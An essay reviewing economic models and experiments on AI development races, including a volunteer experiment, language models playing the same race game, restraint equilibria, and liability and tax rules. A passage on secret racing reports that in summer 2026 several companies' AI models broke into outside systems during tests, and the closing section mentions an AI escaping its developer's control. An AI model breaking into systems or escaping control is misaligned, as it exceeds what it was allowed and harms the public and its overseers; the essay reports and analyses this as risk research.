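Company records rarely show whether a developer was responding to a rival or to something else. An experiment can rule out most other causes because the researcher sets the rewards and matches competitors at random. The closest thing to such an experiment is a simplified AI race between paid volunteers, based on an earlier theoretical model.

### When careful developers survive

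Han, Pereira and colleagues (2019), in *To regulate or not*, model a population of 100 developers who race each other in pairs. In every round, each developer does either safe or unsafe work. Developers tend to copy whoever earns more per round, so successful strategies spread. The model has six main inputs, shown here with the values used in most of its examples:

- The goal takes 100 steps in a short race and a million in a long one.
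- Unsafe work is 1.5 times as fast as safe work.
- Safe work costs 1 per round.
- The two developers share an income of 4 per round, in proportion to their speeds.
- The first to reach the goal wins a prize of 10,000.
- A developer that always works unsafely has some chance of a disaster, which wipes out its earnings. The chance is proportionally lower if it works unsafely only some of the time.

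Some developers are always safe and some are always unsafe. Others are conditionally safe, which means they start with safe work and then copy the rival's last move.

In a short race, the prize matters far more than the income. Against a safe rival, an unsafe developer wins the whole prize and a safe one wins half. Against an unsafe rival, an unsafe developer wins half and a safe one wins nothing. Over the two races, the unsafe developer wins three times as much. It also finishes 1.5 times as fast, so it earns 4.5 times as much per round if it avoids disaster. Safe work is favoured only if the chance of disaster is above 1 − 1/4.5, or 78 percent, although developers would earn more if they were all safe whenever that chance is above 33 percent. Copying the rival doesn't help, because a developer that has lost the first round never catches up.

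In a long race, the prize is too distant to matter much. A conditionally safe developer loses a little income in the first round and then keeps pace with its unsafe rival. If nobody gets caught working unsafely, conditional safety is favoured over constant unsafe work once the chance of disaster is above 25 percent. This assumes the developer that finishes second escapes the disaster, even though it copied its rival's unsafe work. If the winner's disaster ruins both, the threshold is 50 percent. In a short race, ruining both instead of only the winner makes almost no difference, because the second-place developer has very little to lose.

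Han and colleagues conclude that regulators should sometimes encourage risk-taking, because developers can earn more when all of them are unsafe. But they count only the developers' earnings, and counting harm to the public would make safe work preferable at lower levels of risk. Adding competitors makes safety harder to sustain. With five developers in a short race, safe work is favoured only when the chance of disaster is above 94 percent, because a single unsafe developer can take the prize from the rest.

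*Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (Cimpeanu, Santos and colleagues, 2020) varied which developers raced each other. Unsafe work became less common in short races when a few developers had many rivals and most had only a few. In a long race, making the developer with the most rivals always work safely was usually enough to convert a population of 1,000 to safe work. But that developer is influential partly because the model adds up its earnings from all its races. When the researchers divided earnings by the number of rivals, most of the benefit disappeared. The network is also a poor match for frontier AI, which has only a handful of leading developers, most of whom compete with one another.

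### The experiment

For *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) recruited 471 people through Prolific, a website where people take part in research for pay. Of these, 340 finished. Most of the others ran out of time or failed a test on the rules.

Participants played in random, anonymous pairs, each acting as a company in a technology race. In every round, both players chose between options labelled SAFE and UNSAFE without seeing the other's choice. They then saw each other's move, earnings, progress and accumulated risk. The race lasted at least five rounds and, from the fifth on, had a 20 percent chance of ending after each round, for an expected length of nine rounds. Whoever was ahead at the end won 100 units, worth £2, and players who tied split the prize. Everyone who finished also received a fixed £2.

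The table shows what a player earned and how far the player advanced in one round.

| | Rival chooses safe | Rival chooses unsafe |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **Player chooses safe** | 1.0 units, 1 step | 0.6 units, 1 step |
| **Player chooses unsafe** | 2.4 units, 1.5 steps | 2.0 units, 1.5 steps |

Choosing unsafe raises a player's earnings from 1.0 to 2.4 if the rival chooses safe, and from 0.6 to 2.0 if the rival chooses unsafe. Either way, the player gains 1.4 units and half a step, and the rival loses 0.4 units.

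At the end of the race, a player who won or tied could suffer a setback and lose everything earned in it. Losers faced no such risk. The chance of a setback was the share of rounds in which the player had chosen unsafe, multiplied by a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 percent, depending on the group. With a maximum of 60 percent, a winner who had chosen unsafe in a third of the rounds had a 20 percent chance of a setback.

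The 1.4 units were worth less than 3 pence, so the prize was the bigger temptation. If the race lasts nine rounds and both players always choose safe, each earns 9 units plus half the prize, for a total of 59. If one player instead chooses unsafe just once, that player finishes half a step ahead and takes the whole prize, for a total of 110.4 units if there is no setback. With a maximum risk of 60 percent, the chance of a setback is 6.7 percent, so the player can expect about 103 units. With a maximum of 90 percent, the player can expect about 99 units, still far more than 59.

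But a rival can do the same. The table shows what each player can expect if both always make the same choice, next to what people did from the second round on.

| Maximum risk | Participants | Earnings if both are always safe | Earnings if both are always unsafe | Actual share of unsafe choices |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | 97 | 59 | 61 | 64.0% |
| 60% | 105 | 59 | 27 | 55.8% |
| 90% | 136 | 59 | 7 | 56.4% |

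Fernández Domingos and Han predicted more safe choices at 90 percent than at 60 percent, but found no difference. They added the 10 percent group later. Its members chose unsafe more often, but they also played at a different time, and 69 percent of them were from South Africa, compared with 23 percent of the 60 percent group. The difference in unsafe choices was no longer statistically significant after adjusting for people's backgrounds and partners' influence on each other.

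The small effect of risk is surprising. A single unsafe move was tempting in every group, but at 90 percent risk people made unsafe moves in more than half the rounds, which was very costly if they won. An updated version of Han's model predicts almost no unsafe choices at that level if people strongly favour whatever pays best. The model fits the data best when earnings only weakly influence which strategies people adopt.

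### Following the rival

People were more likely to choose the unsafe option if their rival had just done so. In one analysis, a rival's unsafe move multiplied the odds of an unsafe choice by about 2.4. For someone who would otherwise have chosen the unsafe option half the time, that raises the probability to about 70 percent. People's general appetite for risk, measured beforehand by a choice among six gambles, didn't predict their choices in the race.

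This is good evidence of a link, but weaker evidence that the rival's move was the cause. The researchers looked for the link after their main predictions had failed. They had also registered a different analysis in advance, which allowed for some pairs being more reckless than others throughout. In that analysis, when a player's own last move was safe, the odds of an unsafe move were only about a third higher after a rival's unsafe move, and the result narrowly missed statistical significance.

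The rivals' moves weren't random either. An impulsive player's unsafe move might provoke a cautious rival into making one, and the player might then make another for reasons unrelated to the rival. In the first analysis, that second move could look like a reaction. Replacing the rival with a computer that sometimes chose at random would give a cleaner test.

There is less evidence that people took risks because they were behind, despite the paper's title. When both players had just chosen safe, each step a player was behind raised the odds of an unsafe choice by about a third. That result was barely statistically significant, and only when the analysis accounted for first-round choices. After choosing unsafe themselves, players who were ahead were, if anything, more likely to do so again than those who were behind.

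Everyone in the experiment had a rival, so it can't show how much risk people would have taken alone. A comparison group that earned the same rewards for speed without a rival would have helped to show this.

### Language models in the same race

In *Humans Are More Diverse*, Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026) had seven AI models play the two-player game against copies of themselves. The table compares the models' first five rounds with the human participants' first five.

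| Player | Unsafe choices |
| --- | --- |
| GPT-5-nano | 17% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 22% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 33% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 54% |
| People | 56% |
| Three Gemini models | 73–83% |

GPT-5.4-nano had nearly the same average as people, but the rival's last move was one of the worst predictors of the model's next choice. For people, it was by far the best predictor. Claude Sonnet 5 was the most similar to people in this respect, although it chose the unsafe option much less often.

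Most of the models also had a much narrower range of behaviour than people did. The researchers sorted the races into eleven common patterns of play, and people showed all eleven. Nearly all of the Claude models' races fell into just two, and in each of these both players began with safe moves. Some models also responded to risk far more than people did. Claude Opus 5 almost always chose the unsafe move at a maximum risk of 10 percent and almost never did at 90 percent.

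Two of the models also played in larger groups.

| Model | Three players | Four players | Five players |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5-nano | 16.2% unsafe | 26.8% unsafe | 21.9% unsafe |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 83.7% unsafe | 87.0% unsafe | 84.0% unsafe |

Neither model took steadily more risk as the group grew, though Han's theory might suggest they would. But there were only ten races for each combination of model, group size and risk level, and changing the number of players also changed the payoffs and the length of the instructions. GPT-5-nano chose unsafe more often when it was in last place (33 percent of the time) than when it was leading (20 percent). That gap reversed when its instructions described the company's executive as moderately or strongly inclined to take risks.

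It isn't clear how well the models understood the game. Pham and colleagues tested comprehension in detail on another model, the small Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. It recalled the rules correctly 97 percent of the time but worked out how a round changed the state of the race only 22 percent of the time. The seven main models may have understood the game better, especially the larger ones.

These results are weak evidence of what people at AI companies would do. They matter more if companies let AI agents make development decisions. A company might then become more or less cautious just by switching models or rewording its instructions. Among the models tested this way, changing the description of the executive from the most cautious to the most daring raised the share of unsafe choices by 50 to 98 percentage points.

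### Risk that falls on the player

In the human experiment, only the player who took a risk could suffer the setback. That setup is closer to Dafoe's case, where developers take risks with their own property, than to a disaster that harms everyone. A player could also avoid the danger by losing the race, but losing would not protect a player in Gan's model or Fudenberg and Koh's.

An unsafe move hurt the rival by taking 0.4 units and reducing the rival's chance of winning the prize. That harm is business stealing, so the experiment tests whether competitors push each other into taking risks, not whether they neglect the danger to other people.

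A third participant could represent the public, making no decisions but losing some money whenever a company had a disaster. Players might be more careful if a stranger could lose money, but they might also take more risk if the stranger bore the loss instead of them. Comparing the two versions would show how much the externality adds to the pressure from a rival.

### Can volunteers stand in for companies?

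Each volunteer had two minutes to make each choice and a few pounds at stake. At a developer, safety staff, lawyers or the board might stop a risky launch. But people in an organisation can also approve something dangerous because each assumes somebody else has checked it.

The volunteers also knew far more about their rivals than developers do. A developer can see that a competitor has launched a model but usually can't see which tests it skipped, so it may respond to the launch without knowing whether the competitor took a risk. And a developer's options aren't labeled SAFE and UNSAFE. When OpenAI shortened its tests, for example, it said automation had made the longer ones unnecessary.

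In *Rankings and Risk‐Taking in the Finance Industry*, Kirchler, Lindner and Weitzel (2018) had 657 finance professionals and 432 students make investment decisions. Professionals who were doing badly took more risk when they were ranked against others, even if the ranking didn't affect their pay. Students who were behind did so only when their pay depended on beating the others. If AI executives are like the finance professionals, the experiments with volunteers may understate how strongly executives react to falling behind.

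Concern for reputation may not restrain this risk-taking much. In *Social Status and Risk-Taking in Investment Decisions*, Lindner, Kirchler and colleagues (2019) found that publicly announcing the winners or losers made little difference to how much risk finance professionals took, because those who were behind already wanted to catch up for their own satisfaction. But a developer has a reputation for safety to protect as well as one for winning, and neither finance study tested the effect of a reputation for safety.

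Role-playing exercises can include more of the complications. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (2024) describes a game in which participants represent at least four governments or technology companies over several years of AI progress. The game is more realistic than choosing between two buttons, but so much happens at once that it is harder to tell what caused any one decision.

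Perhaps the best evidence from people with careers at stake comes from biology. In *Race to the Bottom*, Hill and Stein (2025) studied scientists competing to be first to publish the structure of a protein. A scientist who keeps working gets a better result but risks being beaten to publication. Structures with more scientific potential attracted more competition, and scientists finished them faster and to a lower standard. The pattern was weaker among scientists whose jobs depended less on publishing first, which suggests that competition was at least part of the cause. However, Hill and Stein measured quality, not danger. Other scientists can redo a poor protein structure, and the study estimates the total cost of doing so for those published since 1971 at $1.5 billion to $8.8 billion.

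## When does one developer's restraint lead its rivals to slow down?

Volunteers in the race experiment tended to follow a rival's unsafe move, and companies could in principle follow a rival's restraint in the same way. At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, Demis Hassabis said he thought he would support a pause if he knew that every competitor would pause too. Amodei agreed, but added that "it's very hard to have an enforceable agreement". In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh start from this exchange and work out when companies could stop each other without an agreement, just by watching what the others do.

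### Stopping where a rival can see it

Two firms advance their technology at the same speed, and each chooses when to stop for good. A firm earns more as its own technology improves and less as its rival's does. While either firm is still advancing, a disaster may permanently end both firms' profits. Once both have stopped, that risk disappears and they keep earning from the technology they have already built.

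In one of the paper's examples, racing carries a hazard of 1 a year, which gives a 63 percent chance of disaster in the first year. A firm's own progress raises its profit at a rate of 50 percent a year, its rival's progress lowers it at 25 percent a year, and firms discount future profits at 10 percent a year. If both firms stop now, each keeps its current profit forever, which is worth 10 times that annual profit. If both race forever, each can expect profits worth only 1/(0.1 + 1 − 0.5 + 0.25), or about 1.2, times its current annual profit.

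Suppose firm A stops and firm B sees it immediately. If B carried on alone forever, its profit would grow faster than before, because A's technology would no longer be improving. But B would still face the full hazard, and carrying on would be worth only 1/(0.1 + 1 − 0.5), or about 1.7. Stopping is worth 10, so B stops. A can work this out in advance, so it is willing to stop first without a promise from B, even if B doesn't care about the public.

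The argument fails if the hazard is below 50 percent a year. B's profit would then grow faster than the hazard reduces it, so B would carry on, and A would have given up its position for nothing.

Even when each firm can see exactly what the other is doing, competition takes them further than one firm would go alone. In another of the paper's examples, the hazard starts at 20 percent and rises as the technology advances. The formulas imply that a firm whose rival never got started would stop after running a 44 percent risk of disaster, while two competing firms can stop together after running a 78 percent risk. Because of business stealing, each keeps going as long as one more step would win it enough business from the other to justify the danger.

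### Slow news and doubtful rivals

If a firm stops and its rival doesn't notice, the rival pulls ahead and takes its customers, while the danger continues as before. In the very dangerous example, stopping first is worth more than racing forever only if the rival notices within 15 years on average. If the rival takes longer to notice, racing forever can be an equilibrium, although there are also equilibria in which both firms stop.

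The limit is as long as fifteen years because racing is nearly worthless in this example. When news reaches the firms faster than that, they do stop, but each would rather the other stopped first, so they may hold out for a while. Fudenberg and Koh show that this extra delay shrinks roughly in proportion to the time the news takes to arrive.

Distrust does more damage. Suppose each firm thinks its rival may be of a kind that never stops, whatever it sees. The paper calls this type "crazy", but a company that sincerely believed the danger was imaginary would behave the same way. Trust is then the probability that the rival would be willing to stop. If firms take two years on average to notice that a rival has stopped, the example gives three levels of trust:

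- Below about 9 percent, every equilibrium is a race that ends in disaster.
- Between about 9 and 17 percent, there are two possibilities. Both firms may stop at once because each expects the other to, or neither may stop because neither will go first.
- Above about 17 percent, a firm is willing to go first if its rival seems likely to hold out. Two firms that are both willing to stop may still race forever, but this is unlikely. If each thinks the chance that the other is willing is 50 percent, the probability is at most 4.4 percent.

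The required levels of trust are low because the race is so deadly that even a small chance of ending it justifies the risk of slowing down first. If the hazard were 0.6 a year instead of 1, a firm would need about 13 percent trust to go first even if its rival noticed immediately, compared with about 5 percent in the original example.

The table shows how the levels change with the speed of the news. They follow from the paper's formulas.

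| Average time to notice that a rival has stopped | Every equilibrium is a race | Both outcomes are possible | A firm is willing to stop first |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 4 years | Below 6.9% | 6.9–30% | Above 30% |
| 2 years | Below 8.7% | 8.7–17% | Above 17% |
| 1 year | Below 11.1% | – | Above 11.1% |
| 6 months | Below 7.9% | – | Above 7.9% |
| 1 month | Below 5.2% | – | Above 5.2% |

Faster news can make firms more likely to race before it makes them less so. Two firms with 8.3 percent trust can both stop at once if news takes four years to reach them, are certain to race if it takes one year, and are again willing to stop if it takes six months.

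But faster news also makes it more attractive to wait and see. If a firm expects a willing rival to stop today, stopping today as well is worth about 1.51 times its annual profit. Racing until it has confirmation that the rival stopped is worth 1.42 with a four-year lag, because the firm would spend years in needless danger if the rival had stopped. With a one-year lag, waiting is worth 1.65, so both firms prefer to wait for confirmation and neither gets any. A six-month lag is short enough to solve this problem, because a firm that stops first can expect a willing rival to follow soon. Stopping first is then worth 1.20, slightly more than the 1.18 from racing forever.

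For AI developers, the relevant lag is how long it takes to confirm that a rival has stopped. A company can announce a pause quickly, but outsiders may be unable to verify it, as with Anthropic's delayed training run.

All of this assumes that stopping ends the danger. If existing AI models stay dangerous, a firm faces that risk even if it stops, so it considers only how much continuing would add to the risk. In an extension of the model, the firm stops when the growth rate of its profit is no more than a threshold, which is the yearly rise in the hazard divided by the sum of the discount rate and the hazard. Suppose the discount rate is 5 percent, the hazard rises by 2 percentage points a year, and profit would grow by 10 percent a year. If the hazard is 5 percent, the threshold is 0.02/0.10, or 20 percent, and the firm stops. If the hazard is 20 percent, the threshold is 0.02/0.25, or 8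 percent, and the firm continues because the greater danger leaves it with less expected future profit to lose.

### Pausing while safety catches up

In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh let firms pause and resume while a safety threshold rises at a fixed speed, g, which is less than the firms' top speed of 1. A firm's capability, A, is the total progress it has made. Firm i's profit per year, when its rival is firm j, is

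e^(αAᵢ − βAⱼ).

Here α is how strongly a firm's own capability raises its profit, and β, which is smaller, is how strongly its rival's capability lowers it. The hazard depends on D, the distance of the more capable firm above the safety threshold. It is zero when D is zero or negative. Above the threshold it is

λ₀ + φ(D),

where λ₀ is a jump that occurs as soon as a firm crosses the threshold, and φ(D) is an additional hazard that stays the same or rises as D grows. In the simplest case φ is zero, so the hazard has a constant value, λ, anywhere above the threshold.

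Suppose both firms are exactly at the threshold. If they pace together, both advance at speed g. Each firm's profit grows at the rate g(α − β), because its own progress helps it and its rival's hurts it, and there is no danger. With a discount rate of r, pacing is worth

1/(r − g(α − β))

times current annual profit. If they race together, profit grows faster, at the rate α − β, but the hazard works like an addition to the discount rate. Racing is therefore worth

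1/(r + λ − (α − β)).

Pacing is at least as good as racing if r − g(α − β) is no more than r + λ − (α − β), which simplifies to

λ ≥ (1 − g)(α − β).

The right-hand side is the profit growth that the firms give up by pacing. The discount rate cancels out. With g = 0.5, α = 0.5 and β = 0.3, the hazard must be at least 0.5 × 0.2, or 10 percent a year.

Below that cutoff, lasting joint pacing is not an equilibrium, because a firm that races forever gets at least as much as it would from joint racing, whatever its rival does. Above the cutoff, a firm would still like to race while its rival paced, since the 25 percentage points of added profit growth would more than make up for a hazard of 15 percent. Pacing can last because each firm knows that if it races, its rival will too.

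Racing stops being an equilibrium once the hazard exceeds a higher cutoff, (1 − g)α, which is 25 percent a year in this example. Suppose a firm is slightly ahead and exactly on the safety threshold, and its rival will race whatever the firm does. If the firm slows to the speed of safety, it gives up (1 − g)α of profit growth but avoids the hazard until the rival catches up. When the hazard is above 25 percent a year, even this short period of safety is worth the lost profit growth. β doesn't affect the decision because the firm can't change whether its rival races.

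The table uses a discount rate of 25 percent because the model requires a rate above α − β. Values are multiples of current annual profit.

| Hazard above the threshold | Value of pacing together | Value of racing together | What can last |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5% a year | 6.7 | 10 | Racing only |
| 15% a year | 6.7 | 5 | Racing or pacing |
| 30% a year | 6.7 | 2.9 | Pacing only |

Both cutoffs depend only on the firms' own profits, so they can be far too high for everyone else. At a hazard of 9 percent a year, these firms would race, and the chance of a disaster within ten years would be 59 percent. Faster safety progress helps by lowering both cutoffs. If g were 0.8, the cutoffs would be 4 and 10 percent.

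Between the cutoffs, the same restraint can succeed or fail depending on what the rival expects. Fudenberg and Koh give an example of a firm that slows down at the threshold while holding a small lead. If its rival is following the pacing strategy, the rival catches up and then slows down too, and both firms are safe from then on. If the rival will race regardless, the slower firm loses its lead in return for a short period of safety. Slowing down until the rival catches up and then racing is worth about 1.5 percent less than racing all along, so the firm doesn't slow down.

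Restraint is also harder to start once both firms are above the threshold, because their existing models stay dangerous until safety catches up, even if they pause. With a hazard of 15 percent and the other settings above, two evenly matched firms following the pacing strategy pause if safety will catch up within about 15 months and race if it would take longer.

The weakest part of this model may be the threshold. In the model, both firms know exactly where it is, and it rises on schedule whatever they do. Real developers disagree about how far safety research has progressed, so a developer that thinks it is keeping pace with that research can seem to its rivals to be racing.

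### Progress that rivals can't see

A developer can also race in secret by training stronger models and not releasing them. Fudenberg and Koh add a fixed lag between building a model and deploying it, and rivals learn of the model only when it is deployed. A firm that cheats on joint pacing can therefore build a lead for the length of the lag before its rival notices. With g = 0.5, a year of undetected racing gives the firm a lead equal to half a year's progress at full speed. A rival with the same top speed can never close that lead if the firm keeps racing.

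Pacing can therefore last only if the lag is short enough. The table shows the longest lag that allows pacing, calculated from the paper's formula with the same settings as before.

| Hazard above the threshold | Longest lag at which pacing can last |
| --- | --- |
| 10% a year | None |
| 11% a year | 5 months |
| 12% a year | 11 months |
| 15% a year | 2.4 years |
| 20% a year | 5.9 years |
| 25% a year or more | Any length |

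A few months of secrecy matter only when the firms barely prefer pacing. That may well be the realistic case, since companies that thought the hazard was 20 percent a year would presumably behave very differently from today's companies. The result also implies a drawback to careful testing. If a developer tests a model for six months before release, its rivals don't know what it has during that time unless it tells them or lets an outside evaluator do so.

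In this model, faster news never hurts, whereas in *Racing to Ruin* it can. This is probably because a firm that slows down by mistake can speed up again, so it has less need to wait for proof that its rival has slowed down.

The model also assumes that a hidden AI is harmless until its owner deploys it. That is hard to reconcile with events in the summer of 2026, when several companies' AI models broke into outside systems during tests. If unreleased models are dangerous, racing in secret is also riskier for the company doing it, which should deter it somewhat. But secret racing also exposes the public to a danger that nobody outside the company knows about.

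### When one developer slows down alone

In Fudenberg and Koh's models, a firm can respond to what its rival does. In two other models, one company simply commits to going slower and the others adjust. These two models seem to lead to opposite conclusions.

According to UChicago News' *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*, Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that if one firm can convincingly commit to more safety and less speed, its competitors should slow down too, and all the firms can end up better off.

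An invented example shows how this can happen. Two firms each divide their resources between speed and safety. A firm's chance of reaching AGI first is its share of the total resources the two firms put into speed. If it gets there first, the chance that its AGI causes a disaster equals the fraction of its own resources that it put into speed. The winner gets a payoff of 1 and the loser gets 0 if there is no disaster, and both get −1 if there is one.

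| | Firm A's spending on speed | Firm B's spending on speed | Chance of disaster | A's expected payoff | B's expected payoff |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Neither commits | 20% | 20% | 20% | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| A commits to 10% | 10% | 15.5% | 13% | 0.22 | 0.38 |

B slows down even though A has made it easier for B to win. B's chance of being first rises from 50 to 61 percent, so its precautions are more likely to matter, and it spends more on them. A gains too, because the lower risk of disaster is worth more to it than the lost chance of the prize. But this works only if A can't change its mind. Once B has cut its spending on speed to 15.5 percent, A could raise its own to about 18 percent and expect a payoff of 0.27 instead of 0.22. If B foresaw this, it wouldn't slow down as much.

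Gan is much less hopeful. In this scenario, one of the three racing labs cuts its research share from 50 percent, and the other two adjust. The table compares the result with that of a common rule that holds all three to the same share. Without any restraint, the chance of disaster is 75 percent.

| Restrained lab's research share | Rivals' research share | Chance of disaster, one lab restrained | Chance of disaster, common rule | Part of the common rule's benefit achieved |
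| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.06% | 35% | 57% | 6% | 27% |
| 5% | 44% | 65% | 40% | 28% |
| 10% | 46% | 68% | 52% | 30% |

The rivals do slow down here, but not by much, and the lab that holds back ends up worse off. Gan's formulas imply that a lab that cuts its share to 0.06 percent reduces its chance of the prize from 33 percent to about 1 percent. Its expected payoff falls by about a fifth, while each rival's more than doubles because the rivals get a safer industry and better odds of winning.

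If the prize were different, the rivals would speed up in response to a small amount of restraint. When one lab slows down, each rival's chance of winning rises. A rival with a one-in-three chance then has more to gain from speed, because it moves closer to an even contest, where a head start changes the odds most. But it also already expects to earn more, so any further gain is proportionally smaller. This second effect is stronger when the prize makes up most of what the labs can earn.

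Gan finds that, with N labs, rivals respond to one lab's restraint by slowing down if the prize is worth more than N(N − 2) times one lab's ordinary business, and by speeding up if it is worth less. With two labs the threshold is 0, so the rival always slows down. With three it is 3, which is also the ratio in the scenario, so a very small act of restraint gets almost no response. With four it is 8, so a ratio of 3 would make the rivals speed up.

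The two models differ most in what gives a rival a reason to be careful. In the invented example, which follows the set-up of Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, money a firm takes from speed goes into safety. A firm that is more likely to win also has more reason to make its own AGI safe. Gan fixes each lab's safety share, so a lab that slows down gives the spare compute to its customers. Each lab in Gan's model also takes into account a third of the hazard it creates, regardless of what its rivals do. A rival's restraint therefore changes a lab's odds of winning the prize but gives the lab no new reason to worry about disaster.

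The two analyses also use different baselines, as Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues compare a company's commitment with no commitment, while Gan compares it with a rule that applies to every developer. A company's restraint could make the race safer and still leave most of the danger in place. Gan's analysis fits better if any developer's model can cause a disaster. The more hopeful analysis by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues fits better if the main danger comes from the first AGI and companies would move money from speed to safety once the pressure eased.

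Companies choose only once in both models, so a developer cannot offer to slow down for three months and extend the slowdown only if the others join. This is the kind of restraint that works in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*.

### The case against racing, and the reply to it

In all of these models except the invented example, a company that comes second can keep a business worth protecting. Many advocates of racing, thinking mainly of the United States and China, deny that this will be true of AGI. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* argues that the first country to reach AGI would dominate the second militarily and economically. A government that thinks coming second would be infinitely bad would be rational to remove every safeguard that slows it down.

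Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reply that racing isn't in a country's interest even if it cares only about itself. They argue that advocates of racing underestimate the dangers, which include nuclear instability and too little time for safety research to work. They also doubt that winning would bring complete domination over the losers. They think international cooperation, perhaps backed by carefully designed deterrence, could deliver most of the promised benefits with much less risk.

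Their argument depends on how a country ranks the outcomes, and a small change in the numbers can reverse the ranking. Suppose mutual restraint is worth 0, winning the race is worth 10, and a disaster is worth −100. If the chance of disaster is below about 9 percent, a country gains by racing even when it trusts its rival completely to hold back, as in a prisoner's dilemma. If the chance is higher, its only reason to race is fear that the rival will. If winning were worth 100, the threshold would be 50 percent. So two people who agree about the danger can disagree about which game the countries are playing, because one of them thinks the winner gets much more. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma*, a 2026 post by a philosophy teacher, lets readers put in their own estimates.

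The best reply to the case for cooperation is that two countries could be unable to keep to restraint even if both prefer it, because either could cheat and win before the other had time to react. The post quotes Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, who argued in 2024 that an arms control agreement on AI would be unstable because this kind of "breakout" is too easy. In Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), experts also consider traditional arms control ill-suited to AGI, although they suggest other arrangements, such as an "AI cartel" that would separate military from civilian uses.

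This objection is strong, and Fudenberg and Koh's work on hidden progress helps show when it applies. In their model, a cheater gains a lead but never wins outright, so its rival can always punish it by racing. If a lead of a few months could decide the contest permanently, the threat of racing would not deter cheating.

In Gan's scenario, a four-month lead is small early in the takeoff and very large near the end, so how much a few months gained by cheating are worth probably depends on when the cheating happens. Restraint should therefore be easiest to maintain early in the takeoff, but it also does the least good then.

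## What rules would make developers bear the harm they cause?

A developer in a close race has two reasons to hurry. It won't pay for most of the damage a disaster would do, and it can take business from its rivals by releasing first. Where developers can't restrain each other, a government can change their incentives to hurry. But most of the available rules address only one of these reasons, and a court may treat an agreement between companies to slow down as a cartel.

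### Liability

The obvious rule is that whoever causes harm pays for all of it. Choi and colleagues show why that can be too much. Suppose a safe AI product is worth 8 to society, of which customers gain 6 and the firm gains 2. If the product turns out to be unsafe, it does 80 of damage and the firm has to pay L. With p as the chance that it is unsafe, society gains from a release if

8(1 − p) > 80p,

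and the firm gains if

2(1 − p) > Lp.

The firm gets a quarter of the benefit, so its decision matches society's only if it also pays a quarter of the damage, or L = 20. Both then favour a release whenever the risk is below 1/11, or about 9 percent. If the firm had to pay the full 80, it would release only products with a risk below 2.4 percent. It would withhold a product with a 5 percent risk, although society could expect to gain 3.6 from its release.

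Choi and colleagues' general condition is that the harm the firm doesn't pay for, divided by its liability, should equal the customers' benefit divided by the firm's profit. In this example, both ratios equal 3 (60/20 and 6/2).

Few courts would limit victims to a quarter of their losses. A government could create the same incentives by making the firm pay in full and giving it a subsidy of 6 for a safe product, but it would then have to work out how much customers gain from chatbots. The share of the harm the firm should pay for also depends on pricing. *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2026) models a developer that charges customers everything the product is worth to them. Because that developer receives the whole benefit, it should pay for all the harm.

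Firms still rush to be first even when liability is set correctly. In the earlier race between two firms with identical products, a safe product earned 100 per period, an unsafe one cost its owner 100, and both firms skipped tests that would have caught every unsafe product. If customers gain three times as much as the firms and a disaster does 400 of damage, the right liability is 100. Both firms still release early at that level, and society's expected gain is 140, compared with 180 if they had waited.

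Raising the liability above about 131 would make each firm wait regardless of what the other did. That has no downside in this example because the tests are perfect. With imperfect tests, the higher liability would also deter firms from releasing some products that had passed their tests and were worth releasing.

Choi and colleagues would rather reduce the reward for being first, for instance with public support for open-weight models. They doubt that governments can reduce it enough and conclude that direct regulation such as the European Union's AI Act may be justified.

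Liability is also a weaker deterrent against the worst disasters, because a company can't pay more than it owns. If a disaster costs $20 trillion and a developer worth $1 trillion should pay a quarter of that, it can pay only a fifth of what it owes. The Tribune's *It doesn't go nearly far enough* (2026) reports that Representative Ro Khanna, a California Democrat, wants criminal penalties as well as mandatory liability. Prison might deter executives whom damages would not, because the threat doesn't depend on how much the company owns. Rebelo, Teles and Guerreiro's *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2023), an early version of Guerreiro and his co-authors' work, proposes combining liability with compulsory testing. They found that this gives the best outcome even when developers have limited liability, provided the tests are cheap.

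### Taxes when the developer is an optimist

Liability influences a developer through the damages it expects to pay, so it fails if the developer misjudges the risk. Suppose a product would earn its developer 5. The regulator thinks the product has a 10 percent chance of causing 100 in damage to the public, an expected loss of 10. The developer thinks the chance is 2 percent. If the developer has to pay for the damage after it happens, it expects to pay 2, which is less than the 5 it would earn, so it releases the product.

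The regulator could multiply the charge by five to offset developers' optimism about the risks. But it can't tell which developers are optimistic, so the higher charge would also fall on any that share its view of the risks, and they would hold back products worth having.

Guerreiro and colleagues prove that, in general, a tax equal to the harm actually done leads to the right decisions if the developer and regulator agree about the risk, but to too many releases if the developer is more optimistic. A tax charged before release, based on the regulator's own estimate, does better. In the example, the developer would owe 10 upfront, so it wouldn't release.

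The advance tax does not stop optimistic developers from testing on too many users. In the model, a developer can first try its product on a limited number of users to learn how harmful it is. An optimist expects the trial to go well, so it overvalues the trial and makes it too large. Suppose the chance of learning something rises with the square root of the number of users. A developer that puts the ratio of the trial's benefits to its costs at twice the regulator's figure will then run a trial four times as large as the regulator would choose. The regulator could correct this by taxing optimists more, but then every developer would claim to be a pessimist to avoid the higher tax.

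Guerreiro and colleagues therefore propose that the regulator control release decisions directly, in two stages. It first either allows a full release or requires a trial on a limited number of users. After the trial, it either permits a wider release or orders the developer to withdraw the product. The regulator doesn't need to know what the developer believes. Britain's financial regulator introduced trials of this kind, called regulatory sandboxes, in 2015, and more than 50 regulators now use them. The economists also count Anthropic's restricted release of Claude Mythos as a voluntary trial of this kind.

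The proposal is the best policy only by the regulator's own estimate of the risk, so an overcautious regulator would block useful products. The model also assumes that harm to the public rises in proportion to the number of users, which makes a small trial fairly safe. This assumption suits a chatbot that spreads false information, but not an AI that might escape its developer's control, since it could escape even from a trial with a hundred users.

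This model also has only one developer. If there were several, staged approval would stop them from rushing to market, but they might instead race to be the first to apply for approval.

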